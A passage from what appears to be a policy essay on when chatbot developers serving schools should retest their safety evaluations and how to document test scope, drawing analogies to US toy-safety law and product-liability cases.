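| Tests | 60 conversations, using the filters and system prompt that schools get |
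| Result | One dangerous answer; fixed, then retested with new conversations |
| Date and version | 1 March 2027, version 4.2, with the name of the person who approved it |
| Triggers for retesting | A new model, system prompt, filter or memory feature; a report of an injury; 12 months without a test |

Toy law offers a starting point for deciding when to retest. Children's products need further tests periodically and after a material change, which under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) includes a manufacturing change that could affect whether the product complies. A company can often skip retesting parts that have not changed, and CPSC's *Material Change Testing* gives metal axles as an example. Chatbot developers should be wary of this shortcut, because OpenAI's April update went wrong after it combined changes that had each looked fine. They should retest the whole system after a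 significant change, even if only with the small version of each test.

Each exclusion also needs a trigger for reconsidering it. Suppose the developer leaves out Yoruba-speaking pupils because it expects only one conversation in 10,000 to be in Yoruba. It could check the language of 5,000 randomly chosen conversations each month. If the estimate is right, the developer should find three or more in Yoruba only about 1.4 per cent of the time, so finding three would be a good reason to reconsider. The count could be automated so that nobody has to read pupils' conversations.

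The developer should also check the list after an outside event, such as a lawsuit over a similar product, a published study of a new kind of failure or a widely shared jailbreak. It should add new entries without overwriting old ones, so that a court or auditor can see what the developer knew at each release. It should also keep a working copy of every version of the system it releases, because otherwise nobody can run a test that was left out after an injury occurs.

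A developer can publish most of the record, including which groups and situations it considered, which it left out and why, while keeping the exact test questions secret. Companies that build products on the model need this information most, just as Ford needed to know the speeds at which Goodyear had tested its tyres. A company that reports a danger to CPSC may deny that its product is defective, and a scope record could similarly state that listing a danger is not an admission of fault. That statement would not keep the record out of court, but it might make lawyers less nervous about a complete list.

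Someone also has to be responsible for updating the scope. Textron received a clear warning letter in 2003 and apparently left it with one lawyer. A developer should make sure such letters reach the people who choose the tests.
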